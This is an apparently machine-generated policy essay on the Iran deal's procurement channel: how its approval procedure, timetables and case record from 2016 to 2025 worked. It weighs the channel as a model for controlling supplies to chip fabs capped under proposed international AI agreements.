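# The Iran deal's procurement channel as a model for approving supplies to capped chip fabs

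## The Iran deal, its import controls and the idea of a capped chip fab

The procurement channel was the procedure states used from January 2016 to seek permission to sell Iran nuclear equipment and many industrial goods that a nuclear programme could also use. It was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

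The Iran deal's procedure for approving imports may also suit chip factories, or fabs. Some researchers worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence want governments to limit the production of advanced chips, which AI systems need in large numbers. A fab under such a limit would still need foreign tools, parts, chemicals and engineers to keep running, but some of the same goods would help it exceed the limit. Iran's enrichment plants posed much the same problem. A "capped fab", one whose output or capacity is limited by an international agreement, is hypothetical for now because no such agreement exists.

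### Why limits on enrichment needed a control on imports

Iran concluded the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's High Representative for foreign affairs, a group diplomats call the E3/EU+3. The deal mainly concerned uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at great speed. Power reactors need a few per cent and bombs around ninety. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for either use, so their number and quality largely determine how fast a country could make bomb material.

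In the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed to a ten-year limit of 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, installed for enrichment at its Natanz plant. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold less than 300 kilograms of the product. It could replace a failed centrifuge only with another of the same type. A fab agreement would need a similar rule to allow maintenance but not upgrades.

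Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could count the centrifuges at Natanz, but not machines in a building that Iran had not declared or components in a warehouse. In *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*, Albright and Stricker (2017) warn that Iran might buy goods for a secret centrifuge plant, or stockpile them for a rapid build-up if the deal collapsed. They considered both particularly hard for inspectors to detect, even with the wider access that Iran had promised.

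Iran's past gave reason for the worry. Before 2003, much of its nuclear and missile work relied on goods and help it obtained through front companies, universities and diplomatic channels, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel*. DeLozier traces much of the nuclear programme to the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist.

A total ban on imports would have contradicted the deal, which left Iran a lawful nuclear programme, and would have hurt ordinary factories that use the same goods. Before the channel existed, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Provisions to Limit Future Iranian Illicit Procurements for Its Nuclear Programs* explained that some arrangement had to admit goods for the permitted programme, and perhaps later for civilian industry, while keeping them from a hidden programme. Smugglers could still ignore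 such an arrangement, but once every listed purchase needed approval, any unapproved purchase was a breach, and a government that discovered one did not have to prove what the goods were for.

### The Joint Commission, resolution 2231 and the two lists

The deal between the E3/EU+3 and Iran created a Joint Commission of all its participants, including Iran, to oversee it. *Annex IV* gave the review of supplies to a subgroup, the Procurement Working Group, where Iran also had a seat.

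The deal could bind only its participants, and many industrial suppliers are outside their territory. Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the JCPOA and required "all States without exception" to get the Council's approval, case by case, before supplying listed goods to Iran. This requirement was to last ten years. A state sent the Council a proposal, the working group reviewed it and made a recommendation, and the Council ruled on that. The resolution also contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions.

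The approval requirement also covered training, technical help, finance and brokering if they related to the supply, manufacture or use of a listed item. The working group's guide for governments, *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), told states to put an export and its related maintenance services into one application. This breadth matters for fabs because a visiting engineer can help as much as a shipment of parts.

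The Council defined the goods using two lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that coordinates its members' export rules. The IAEA publishes the lists as the two parts of INFCIRC/254. Part 1, the trigger list, covers specifically nuclear items such as reactors and centrifuges, whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. Part 2, the dual-use list, covers goods that also have other uses, such as carbon fibre, which can go into a centrifuge rotor or a car. A state also had to seek approval for an unlisted item if it judged that it could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work inconsistent with the deal.

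The deal and the resolution each include a clause that prevents their provisions from setting a precedent for any other state. Nobody can therefore cite the channel as an existing duty for other countries, but governments can still agree to copy its design. The deal also did not last. The working group had to continue without the United States from May 2018 (UN Security Council, 2025), and Ford (2025) quotes the IAEA's finding that Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether in February 2021.

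### A fab as a customer

A fab builds chips in patterned layers on silicon wafers thirty centimetres across. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other tools etch that pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it. The cycle repeats dozens of times. The most advanced fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. An older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), sends light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. It can approach EUV's results if the fab exposes the same layer several times.

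A fab rarely makes a purchase as large as a scanner, which stays in service for years, but it must keep making smaller purchases to run one. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The tin gradually fouls the mirror that collects the light, so the fab must replace the mirror periodically. Every coating uses up photoresist, which also spoils in storage, so a fab can stockpile only a limited amount. The toolmaker supplies software, sends engineers to repair and recalibrate the machines, and sells field upgrades, which are new parts or software that make an installed tool faster or more precise.

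Iran depended less on its suppliers than a chip fab does. It manufactured its own centrifuges, whose rotors the deal put under surveillance for twenty years, so import controls could catch only part of what the programme consumed. No fab operator makes its own scanners, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds all the EUV machines. They also judge that nobody could at present build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A hidden plant is therefore less of a concern for chips than it was for Iran, at least for now, but the fear of a stockpile followed by a surge applies almost unchanged.

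### What a cap could limit

Negotiators could cap several different things, and their choice would decide how much work a control on supplies can do.

The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a given period. If a fab making only the largest AI chips were capped at 10,000 wafer starts a month, with about sixty chips per wafer and 70 per cent of them working, it would produce about 420,000 working chips a month. Their total computing power is harder to determine, because a newer process packs more transistors onto each wafer and can raise computing power without an increase in wafer starts. Supplies offer a rough check on such a cap, because a fab's photoresist consumption grows with the number of wafers and layers it processes.

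A cap on the number of scanners is the closest equivalent to the limit at Natanz, and inspectors can count scanners fairly easily. Its weakness is that field upgrades can raise a fab's output without adding scanners. If ten scanners are upgraded from 200 to 220 wafers an hour, they can expose as many wafers as eleven could at the old rate.

An agreement could instead leave production volume unrestricted and forbid a fab from moving to a finer process generation. Denying the fab EUV scanners would not be enough to prevent this, because immersion DUV scanners can also produce finer features through repeated exposures. The agreement would also have to define the limit by something measurable, such as transistor density, because commercial names such as "5 nanometre" no longer correspond to any one dimension on the chip.

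The narrowest cap would cover only AI chips and exempt the chips in phones and cars. It would harm the rest of the economy least, but supply controls could also do the least to enforce it, because fabs use the same scanners, photoresist and engineers to make both kinds of chip.

Inspection is the obvious way to enforce any of these limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a regime of inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Such a regime needs the host government's continuing cooperation, but exporting governments can enforce a control on supplies from outside the country. If a fab is capped at ten scanners, they can withhold an eleventh, and if the host expels the inspectors, they can stop the parts and service that the ten need. They have no such leverage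 over goods the capped country can make itself, and their leverage is weaker the more spare parts the fab has stored.

### Existing plans for chip production

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published plans for international AI agreements and found that only two include both caps on chip production and export controls on fab equipment. One of the two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop anyone from training an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computation. Its regulatory measures include production quotas and export controls on chips and tools.

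The other has a full draft text, a model treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) envisages a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training and track every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre. Under Article VI, which covers production, a technical body would monitor the fabs and the key inputs to chip production, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, could also limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit would leave room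 to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses, but not to build a stockpile that a country could exploit after leaving the agreement.

Under Article VI, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, but sales of AI chip manufacturing equipment do not. Each equipment sale between parties needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would assess the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment or withdraws from the agreement. Sales of either to buyers outside the agreement have a presumption of denial.

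Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long the goods last. An AI chip is typically useful for a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity can produce chips for many years. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain with the other parties' help, and then leaves. The argument is persuasive for scanners but much weaker for photoresist, which a fab uses up faster than a data centre wears out its chips. It is unclear how the argument applies to spare parts, which prolong the life of capacity without adding to it.

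The draft does not resolve these cases. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. The definition gives types of machine as examples, including lithography, deposition and etch tools, but does not mention spare parts, chemicals or service. It leaves a fuller list to an unwritten annex. Article VI in this version also lacks the annual production limit, so it controls the growth of fabs but does not cap their output.

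Another gap is that both versions would let parties trade equipment for other advanced chips among themselves without restriction. Scher and colleagues argue that finished AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. A scanner on order has no such identifying features, so a buyer could describe it as a machine for phone chips and avoid the Council, unless the annex treated every scanner capable of making AI chips as AI equipment.

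If monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible, MIRI's fallback is a ban on making any new AI chips. That would reduce the risk of diversion, but it would also prevent all the harmless uses of those chips. Somebody would still have to check, as *If Anyone Builds It* concedes, that the fabs had closed or were making only other products. Fabs that stayed open would still buy tools and parts, so even a ban would not remove the question of supplies.

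Two other plans use export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to states that have not shown compliance with international safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement closer to the Iran deal's procedure. Members of an agreement would share a list of countries subject to export controls on AI chips and major components, "in effect requiring a license from an international authority". The paper adds that this arrangement seems hard to protect against a country that later decides to break it.

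No published plan for chips appears to name the procurement channel as its model. The treaty text on the book's website cites the JCPOA's confinement of Iran's working centrifuges to two sites as a precedent for gathering AI chips in a few known places. The text's precedents for equipment controls include the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose lists the channel used, but not the channel itself.

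## How an application passed through the procurement channel

Suppose that early in 2017 a German company contracted to sell a computer-controlled machine tool to an Iranian maker of car parts. The most accurate machine tools are on the dual-use list because they can cut centrifuge components as well as gearbox housings. Such a sale would have been ordinary for the channel. According to Albright and Stricker, about two thirds of the first sixteen proposals came from Germany, and six listed the Iranian car industry as the user.

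UN Security Council resolution 2231 made the Council's approval compulsory for such a sale. In Annex IV of the deal, the E3/EU+3 and Iran specified what a proposal must contain and how long its review could take. Two days before the channel opened, the Joint Commission (2016) added an application form, a model end-use certificate and practical arrangements for the Procurement Working Group.

### From the company to its government

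Only states could submit proposals to the Security Council, and the Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group warned firms that the Council would not answer their enquiries. The company therefore applied to the German export licensing authority, as it would for any controlled good.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2015/1861* (2015) required a national authority to send its proposed licence to the Security Council, and barred it from issuing the licence until the Security Council had approved. German officials therefore screened a sale before the Security Council did, and sent on only those they were willing to license. Every proposal that reached the working group already had the support of at least one government.

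If a sale involved several countries, the first state that needed approval submitted a proposal that named the other parties. Those parties, such as an Italian agent or a Turkish haulier, did not need a second approval.

A government unsure whether it had to apply could ask the working group, which aimed to answer within nine working days. The group could advise, by consensus, whether a sale fell within the channel's scope and point out gaps in the paperwork. It would not give a preliminary view on approval. Governments still gave such views informally. According to Albright and Stricker's sources, the six powers advised Kazakhstan not to submit a planned sale of 950 tonnes of natural uranium, because they would not approve it.

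### What Germany had to send

Annex IV listed the "necessary supporting information" for every proposal:

- a description of the item;
- the exporter's name, address, telephone number and email address;
- the same details for the importer;
- a statement of the end use and its location, with an end-use certificate from the Iranian authorities;
- the export licence number;
- the date of the contract;
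- details of transport.

The last three could be submitted later, as long as the Council received them before the goods were shipped. German exporters needed this concession because EU law did not allow a final licence until the Council had approved the sale. It also let a government apply while the two companies were still negotiating.

The Joint Commission wanted descriptions more specific than "tools" and more informative than a product name alone. For the machine tool, Germany would give the entry on the dual-use list and the technical values that put the tool on that list, such as its accuracy. A data sheet, the price and a picture were optional. If the importer was only a dealer, Germany also had to identify the final user.

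Two Iranian bodies could issue the end-use certificate. The Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran signed for goods going to the nuclear programme, and the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade signed for civilian goods outside it. The car-parts maker therefore needed the ministry's signature, in ink and on official headed paper. The model certificate also had spaces for the user's signature and the place where the machine would run, which might be a factory in a different city from the office that ordered it.

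Both signatories promised that nobody would use the machine, or any replica of it, for weapons of mass destruction or for any purpose other than the declared one. The ministry also promised that the machine would not change hands within Iran without Germany's consent, and that Germany could check its use. If the machine turned up in a centrifuge workshop, the Iranian state would have broken its own written promise and could not present the diversion as a private firm's fraud.

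Germany sent the file by email, ideally in a machine-readable format. Albright and Stricker report that Western governments had wanted a compulsory online form, but Russia objected. They considered the email system clumsy and prone to typing errors, though manageable while proposals were few. A file could be in any of the UN's six official languages, and the Secretariat translated it before the review period began. An incomplete file was likely to be disapproved.

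### What one proposal could cover

The approval requirement extended to installing a listed machine tool, training its operators and repairing it. Maintenance was covered because the requirement applied to services related to a listed item's "use". A technician's visit to Iran to recalibrate a listed machine therefore needed approval, even if the machine had been there for years and the technician brought no parts. Under the resolution's wording, a replacement part that appeared on neither list needed no approval of its own, but the visit to fit it did.

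The requirement applied to supplies or sales from a state's territory, by its nationals, or using its ships or aircraft, wherever the goods came from. It covered, for example, a German trader in Dubai who sold a Japanese machine to Iran. It also covered a country that let Iran buy a stake in uranium mining on its territory.

Under the catch-all for unlisted goods, each exporting state judged for itself whether an item might aid forbidden nuclear work, so two governments could reach different answers about the same pump. The Council of the European Union reduced that risk among its members with an extra list of sensitive goods. National authorities licensed these goods themselves after giving the other members ten days' notice, but took a case to the Security Council if they judged that the goods could serve the forbidden activities.

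The two main lists could also change during the deal. A new version bound exporters only once the Security Council adopted it, as it did for both lists on 1 August 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items Referred to in Paragraph 2* (2017).

Germany could put the machine, its software, installation, operator training and a maintenance contract into one proposal. Payment, freight and insurance directly tied to an approved sale could also count as approved if Germany supplied the details beforehand. This spared the exporter separate applications, but the working group decided on each proposal as a whole, so a participant with doubts about one item had to reject or accept the whole application.

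An approval covered only the goods in the original proposal. If the car-parts maker later wanted a listed measuring machine to go with its new tool, Germany had to submit a new proposal, even if the buyer and the factory were the same. A change to the quantity, exporter, importer or end use during the review might also require resubmission, because it altered the facts that the participants were judging. A new contract date or shipping route required only an update.

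Approvals set a strict limit on quantity because of the fear of stockpiling. A car-parts line might need one machine but be unable to use four, and if an approval had allowed the number to grow, the buyer could have stockpiled the extras without another review.

The certificate offered only two descriptions of the end use, Iran's nuclear programme under the deal or a non-nuclear civilian purpose, and neither fit a military buyer. Albright and Stricker report that during a trial of the procedure in December 2015, Iran argued with Russian support that military matters were outside the working group's remit. On that view, the group could not stop a sale that turned out to have a military end use and could only pass it to the Security Council. Albright and Stricker expected the United States to block such a sale there, but they thought the argument might damage the group's standing. Under the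 Joint Commission's arrangements, if the E3+3 and Iran agreed that a proposal fell outside the channel's scope, the coordinator could return it to the Council "without action".

Temporary exports needed the full procedure, including the Iranian certificate, even if a company only wanted to show a machine at a Tehran trade fair and then bring it home. The model certificate had a box for such cases, with the fair's date and sponsor and a statement that no Iranian entity would take permanent possession. The participants promised only to try to handle these proposals faster. Some caution was reasonable because engineers can learn a good deal from a machine in a week. The certificate's ban on misusing replicas shows that the drafters had considered copying.

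### The working group's review

In New York, the UN Secretariat passed Germany's proposal at once to the members of the Security Council and to the coordinator of the Joint Commission, a representative of the EU's foreign policy chief. The coordinator had one working day to forward it to the participants in the working group, and the review period began then.

The IAEA received a copy of an application only when the goods were for nuclear use, so it would not have seen the one for the car-parts machine. Security Council members outside the working group could send in information and opinions, which the Council encouraged the Joint Commission to consider.

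Each participant then had 20 working days to approve, reject or ask for more time. A single request extended the review by ten working days, unless a participant had already rejected the proposal. If every participant approved before the deadline, the coordinator closed the review and sent the Council a positive recommendation within one working day.

| Stage | Who acted | Limit in working days |
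|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the proposal | Coordinator | 1 |
| First review | Working group | 20 |
| Extension, if anyone asked for it | Working group | 10 |
| Request to refer a disapproval | At least two participants | 5 |
| Review of the disapproval | Joint Commission | 10 |
| Action on the recommendation | Security Council | 5 |

The limits add up to 51 working days, a little over ten weeks. If all the participants had approved the machine tool by the end of the first week, Germany could have had its answer in about twelve working days. Neither figure includes the time the German authority, the Iranian ministry and the translators needed before the review began.

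The founding texts set slightly different timetables. In resolution 2231, the Council asked for a recommendation within 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, and made no allowance for a referral to the Joint Commission. Annex IV gave the coordinator up to 35 working days to report, or 45 if the Joint Commission had to take up the case.

If no participant had objected within 30 working days, the coordinator had to send a positive recommendation, even if some participants had never replied. The Joint Commission did not specify what should happen on the twentieth day if a participant had neither answered nor asked for an extension. The natural reading is that the file stayed open for ten more days, which would mean that a government could delay a sale, but not block it, by not replying.

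A government had to object to block a sale, and one objection was enough. Iran and the six powers had one vote each, seven in all. The EU's representative ran the process but took no part in decisions on transfers. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the number of votes fell to six.

Any two participants could refer a disapproval to the Joint Commission within five working days. Germany had a seat, so it needed only one ally to reopen its own case, while a supplier outside the group, such as Japan, needed two participants to act for it. The Joint Commission then had ten working days to decide by consensus, which had to include the government that had objected. The other participants could therefore try to persuade the objector but could not outvote it. By contrast, five of the deal's eight participants, counting the EU, could settle a dispute over inspectors' access to suspect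 sites.

This rule also let the strictest participant set the standard. The Council had asked the Joint Commission to recommend approval where a proposal was consistent with the resolution and with the deal's provisions and objectives, which left much room for judgement. Albright and Stricker urged the United States to presume denial until the channel was better established. They would have relaxed that presumption only if the buyers had no involvement with Iran's military industries and the goods were rigorously checked after delivery. The United States could apply this test without the other participants' agreement, because its disapproval alone was enough to block a proposal.

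Iran voted on its own imports, but it had little reason to reject a purchase that an Iranian authority had already certified. Its seat may have mattered more for its effect on the other participants. The coordinator passed every approval and disapproval to all participants, so Iran learned who had objected. Governments that objected were supposed to supply relevant information "as appropriate", with regard for the need to protect confidences. A government that knew from its intelligence services that a buyer was a front company run by Iran would have had to explain its objection in front of Iran.

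When a negative recommendation went to the Council, the coordinator attached any reasons and questions the participants had given, and the Council forwarded them to the applicant. Germany could then resubmit the application under the same reference number, preferably explaining what it had changed.

Albright and Stricker considered the whole timetable too short. Officials from the six powers told them that each agency typically had between one and five days to examine a proposal, because several agencies had to review it in turn before their government could reply. That is little time to trace the owners of an unfamiliar Iranian company, and an agency's failure to finish in time would not necessarily stop the sale.

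The group was supposed to meet every three weeks, or about eight times between 7 July and 22 December 2016. It met six times in that period, according to the Joint Commission's second report to the Council (2016). Having fewer meetings did not necessarily delay any application, because each government sent its vote directly to the coordinator.

### Keeping the application from competitors

Germany's file would have included the machine's specifications, the buyer's identity and perhaps the price. Officials in China, the United States and other countries with their own machine-tool industries would have read it. A manufacturer might reasonably have feared that a rival would hear of the order and make the Iranian customer a better offer.

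The participants promised in the Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* not to take commercial advantage of what they read, to respect the applicants' proprietary rights, and to prevent unauthorised disclosure, with physical security where appropriate. The coordinator marked each transmission "PWG in Confidence", and the members of the Security Council also had to treat the documents as confidential.

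The statement has five short paragraphs and includes no penalty or complaints procedure. A company that suspected a leak would have had to rely on its own government to raise the matter or on whatever protection the other country's law offered.

### The Security Council's five days

The UN Security Council made the final decision, though it rarely had to act. Under *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a note by the Council's president, a recommendation was "deemed to be approved" five working days after it arrived unless the Council had adopted a resolution rejecting it. The Council approved the machine tool by letting this deadline pass without a vote, and then notified Germany.

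Any of the Council's fifteen members could call for a vote to reject a recommendation. Under the note, that member was asked to give its reasons and could request an informal meeting. The Council still had to adopt the rejection within the same five days, with at least nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

The Security Council was very unlikely to reverse a working group recommendation to approve a sale. All five permanent members had seats in the group when the channel opened, so each could already have blocked the sale there. The United States lost that ability when it left the group in 2018. It could still ask the Council to reject a positive recommendation, but any other permanent member could veto the attempt.

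Negative recommendations also became final unless the Council rejected them. A permanent member that had objected in the working group could protect its objection with its veto, but Germany and Iran had no veto in the Council. In theory, the Council could have rejected a recommendation that rested on their objection alone, although the note did not make clear whether that would have authorised the sale.

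Missile-related goods were outside the channel, and a state could supply them only if the Council itself decided in advance to permit it. The Council normally sought such decisions by consensus under a no-objection procedure, so one member's objection prevented a quick approval. By contrast, a Council member who objected to the machine tool had to assemble a majority to block it. A proposal that included goods on both the nuclear and the missile lists went through the working group first.

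### From approval to delivery

After approving the application, the Council sent Germany a letter with a reference number. The letter could travel with the machine for customs officers and other authorities to inspect. Germany could then issue its licence, and it had to send the Council any missing licence number, contract date or transport details.

The exporter followed ordinary customs procedure at the border. The Austrian finance ministry's guideline on the EU rules, *AH-2616, Arbeitsrichtlinie Iran-Embargo* (2016), required an exporter to state in its export declaration that it held a valid licence and to give the licence number.

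Germany then had ten days from the delivery to notify the Council. It also had to notify the IAEA, because the machine was on the dual-use list. The agency would learn of a machine tool for civilian use only after the sale, although it would have seen the application for one meant for nuclear use from the start.

### Transactions that needed only a notice

Some of the most obviously nuclear trade did not need approval. *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), a briefing for member states by the UN Security Council's facilitator for the resolution, groups these exceptions by when the supplier had to report them.

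Suppliers to light-water reactors, such as the one at the Russian-built Bushehr power station, could notify the Council and, for listed goods, the IAEA up to ten days after the supply. This exception covered reactor equipment, low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies, and dual-use goods for use only in such reactors.

Three other activities required ten days' notice to the Council and the Joint Commission. These were converting two groups of centrifuges at the Fordow enrichment plant to make stable isotopes (non-radioactive materials for uses such as medicine), rebuilding the Arak heavy-water reactor to an agreed design, and exporting Iran's enriched uranium above the 300-kilogram limit in exchange for natural uranium. The same exception covered related training, finance and technical assistance.

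Rebuilding the reactor and converting the centrifuges were part of the deal, and both were meant to end up less useful for weapons than the originals. There was therefore a case for not letting one participant hold up work that all of them had already accepted. The supplier still had to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and secure a right to verify the end use.

Albright and Stricker still objected to the exemptions, though less to the one for Bushehr. They report that Russia, with China's support, pressed for the exemptions at Fordow and Arak, where the two countries were doing the work. In Fordow's case, they feared that Iranian specialists who visited Russia to discuss isotope production could learn things that would also improve uranium centrifuges. They also doubted that Russia and China would report everything.

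The other participants had ten days' warning, so they had time to protest, but they could not vote. They could take a suspicious transaction to the Joint Commission under the deal's dispute procedure, which was a much more serious step than rejecting a proposal.

The Security Council had planned to extend this lighter treatment to everything in the channel if the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. States would then have needed only to give notice ten working days before each supply. The IAEA never reached that conclusion for Iran. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975* (2025), less than two months before the approval requirement was due to expire.

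## What the channel handled from 2016 to 2025

States sent the Security Council 52 proposals in almost ten years, or about five a year. The Council approved 37 and rejected five, and the applicants withdrew the other ten (Frazier, 2024, *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*). The facilitator was an ambassador whom the Council chose each year to oversee resolution 2231. Only five states applied, including some outside the deal.

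Applications rose slowly until the United States left the deal in May 2018, and then declined. Many officials had expected a flood of them, according to Bauer and DeLozier's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* (Washington Institute, 2018). The last application arrived between 18 December 2020 and 24 June 2021, the period covered by *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021).

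| Date | Proposals to date | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Under review | Average calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | under 46 |
| December 2017 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 0 | under 49 |
| June 2018 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 | – |
| December 2018 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 | under 50 |
| December 2019 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 50 |
| December 2020 | 51 | 35 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 50 |
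| June 2021 to December 2024 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The Washington Institute published the figures for June 2018, and the rest come from the facilitators. Subtracting later decisions from later totals gives the outcomes for 2017.

### How often the Council refused

The Council refused five of the 42 proposals that were not withdrawn, or 12 per cent. Those 42 were not a random sample of the sales exporters might have proposed, because national authorities had already screened out sales they disliked, and the six powers had talked Kazakhstan out of its uranium sale before it applied. Even with a random sample of that size, the underlying refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 per cent.

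The ten withdrawals make the rate even harder to interpret. A government that learns of a likely objection has a good reason to withdraw and avoid a formal refusal, but the facilitators gave no reasons for individual cases. One proposal withdrawn in 2016 was for a display, so it may have been withdrawn because the event had passed. The share of proposals that failed is 29 per cent if every withdrawal is counted as a refusal and 10 per cent if none is.

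The Council's first three rejections all came in the second half of 2017. *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) lists six approvals, three rejections and three withdrawals by applicants for that period. At about that time, Albright and Stricker were urging the United States to deny proposals by default. The United States does not seem to have taken the advice, because its objection alone could stop a sale, yet the Council approved 14 proposals in the year to June 2018 and rejected only those three.

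The 52 cases are better evidence that the procedure could work at all, because governments that were openly hostile to one another on most questions about Iran still agreed dozens of times on particular machine tools. Whether their decisions were right depends on where the goods went after delivery.

### What Iran bought through it

The most detailed public account of the goods, by Albright and Stricker, covers only the first 16 proposals. It lists machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine, frequency changers (which control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges), capacitors, carbon fibre and a plunger pump. Some of the German proposals appear to have been for equipment that Germany had refused to license before the deal.

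Besides the six proposals for the car industry, two named oil and gas companies as the users, and makers of aluminium cans, medicines, dental products and cement accounted for one each. Three were for goods on temporary display. The remaining proposal was for the nuclear industry, with Russia sending Iran yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, as payment for heavy water. *Second report of the Facilitator on the implementation of Resolution 2231* (Cardi, 2017) lists a trigger-list proposal that a state submitted on 15 November 2016 and the Council approved on 28 December, which was probably this one.

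In its first year and a half, the working group mostly judged whether a civilian factory might pass a machine to a secret programme. It had almost no practice in judging what the capped enrichment plant itself should receive, because Iran built its own centrifuges. For a body that ruled on supplies to capped fabs, nearly all applications would concern the capped plants themselves, and the buyer's identity would rarely be in doubt. Its difficult task would be judging how the goods would affect a fab's output, and the Iranian cases offer very little guidance on that.

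The later proposals may have been different, but the facilitators did not publish the names of the users or suppliers. They usually reported only which control list applied, which in most periods was the dual-use list. The supplier base also stayed narrow. All five proposals from June to November 2018 came from one state, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2018), the second of two that year. One state also sent all three proposals that the working group received in the second half of 2020, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2020).

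### How long the decisions took

Submissions took an average of 50 calendar days to reach an outcome. A review extended to its limit of 30 working days, followed by the Council's five, takes 49 calendar days. Without the extension, the two stages take 35. The average therefore suggests that participants commonly used the extra time, but the facilitators did not report the number of extensions. A mixture of quick approvals and long disputes could produce the same average, as could participants who never replied and let reviews run to the thirtieth working day.

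The few cases with known dates fit the first reading. Two proposals from 6 October 2016 were approved on 17 November, 42 days later, and the trigger-list proposal took 43 days, over a period that included Christmas. Public holidays and document translation may explain some of the time beyond five weeks, but probably not all of it.

Proposals took slightly longer to process as cases accumulated. Cardi (2017), in *Report of the Facilitator for the implementation of Resolution 2231*, gave an average of less than 46 days in June 2017, when the Council had finished with 12 proposals. By December it had finished with 24, and the average was just under 49 days. The second dozen, which included the first three refusals, must have averaged about 52 days.

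One proposal seems to have taken far longer than average. The average processing time was 48 days in June 2019, according to the United Nations (2019), and 50 days that December. Only one proposal was completed in between. If the facilitators counted only finished cases and rounded to whole days, that proposal took at least three months. The rules allowed little more than ten weeks, even with a referral to the Joint Commission. The published reports contain no explanation for the delay.

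A backlog cannot have caused the seven-week average. In its busiest half-year, from December 2017 to June 2018, the working group received 13 proposals, about two a month, and held seven meetings, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2018), the first of two that year. Governments took most of the time they were allowed even when they had few proposals to review. If fab approvals used the same deadlines, most answers would probably arrive close to the limit. That wait would be manageable for a car-parts maker that orders a machine tool months ahead, but not for a fab with a scanner standing idle until a part arrives.

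Deadlines that treat silence as consent can also cause disputes. In August 2019 Russia asked the Council to permit an export of equipment to Iran under the resolution's missile provisions. Three members asked for a refusal, and the facilitator recorded the proposal as disapproved (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019, *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator*). Russia maintained that it had approval because nobody had formally objected before the deadline, and it was still asking for a correction in June 2021. Byrne Nason, by then the facilitator, drafted a letter declining to issue one, and a Council member objected to the letter.

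### What the American departure changed

On 9 May 2018, a day after President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the deal, the working group's coordinator learned that the United States was leaving the group too. The United States restored its own sanctions in two stages, on 7 August and 5 November, according to the *Sixth six-month report of the Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018).

The United States' departure had no visible effect on how strictly the group judged proposals. By June 2018, 24 of the 34 completed proposals had ended in approval (71 per cent), and afterwards 13 of 18 did (72 per cent). The Council also disapproved a proposal that arrived between December 2018 and June 2019, after the United States had left the group, so other governments were willing to refuse sales too. These numbers are small, and the sales that exporters still proposed after 2018 may have been unusually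 safe ones.

The larger effect was on exporters. The United States had lost its vote on each sale, but it could still punish a foreign company for making one, even if the Council had approved it. The Washington Institute warned that American sanctions would cover the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran, and that commercial importers might fall under the measures against Iran's energy, shipping, shipbuilding and car industries. Carmakers and their suppliers had been the largest group of users in the early proposals.

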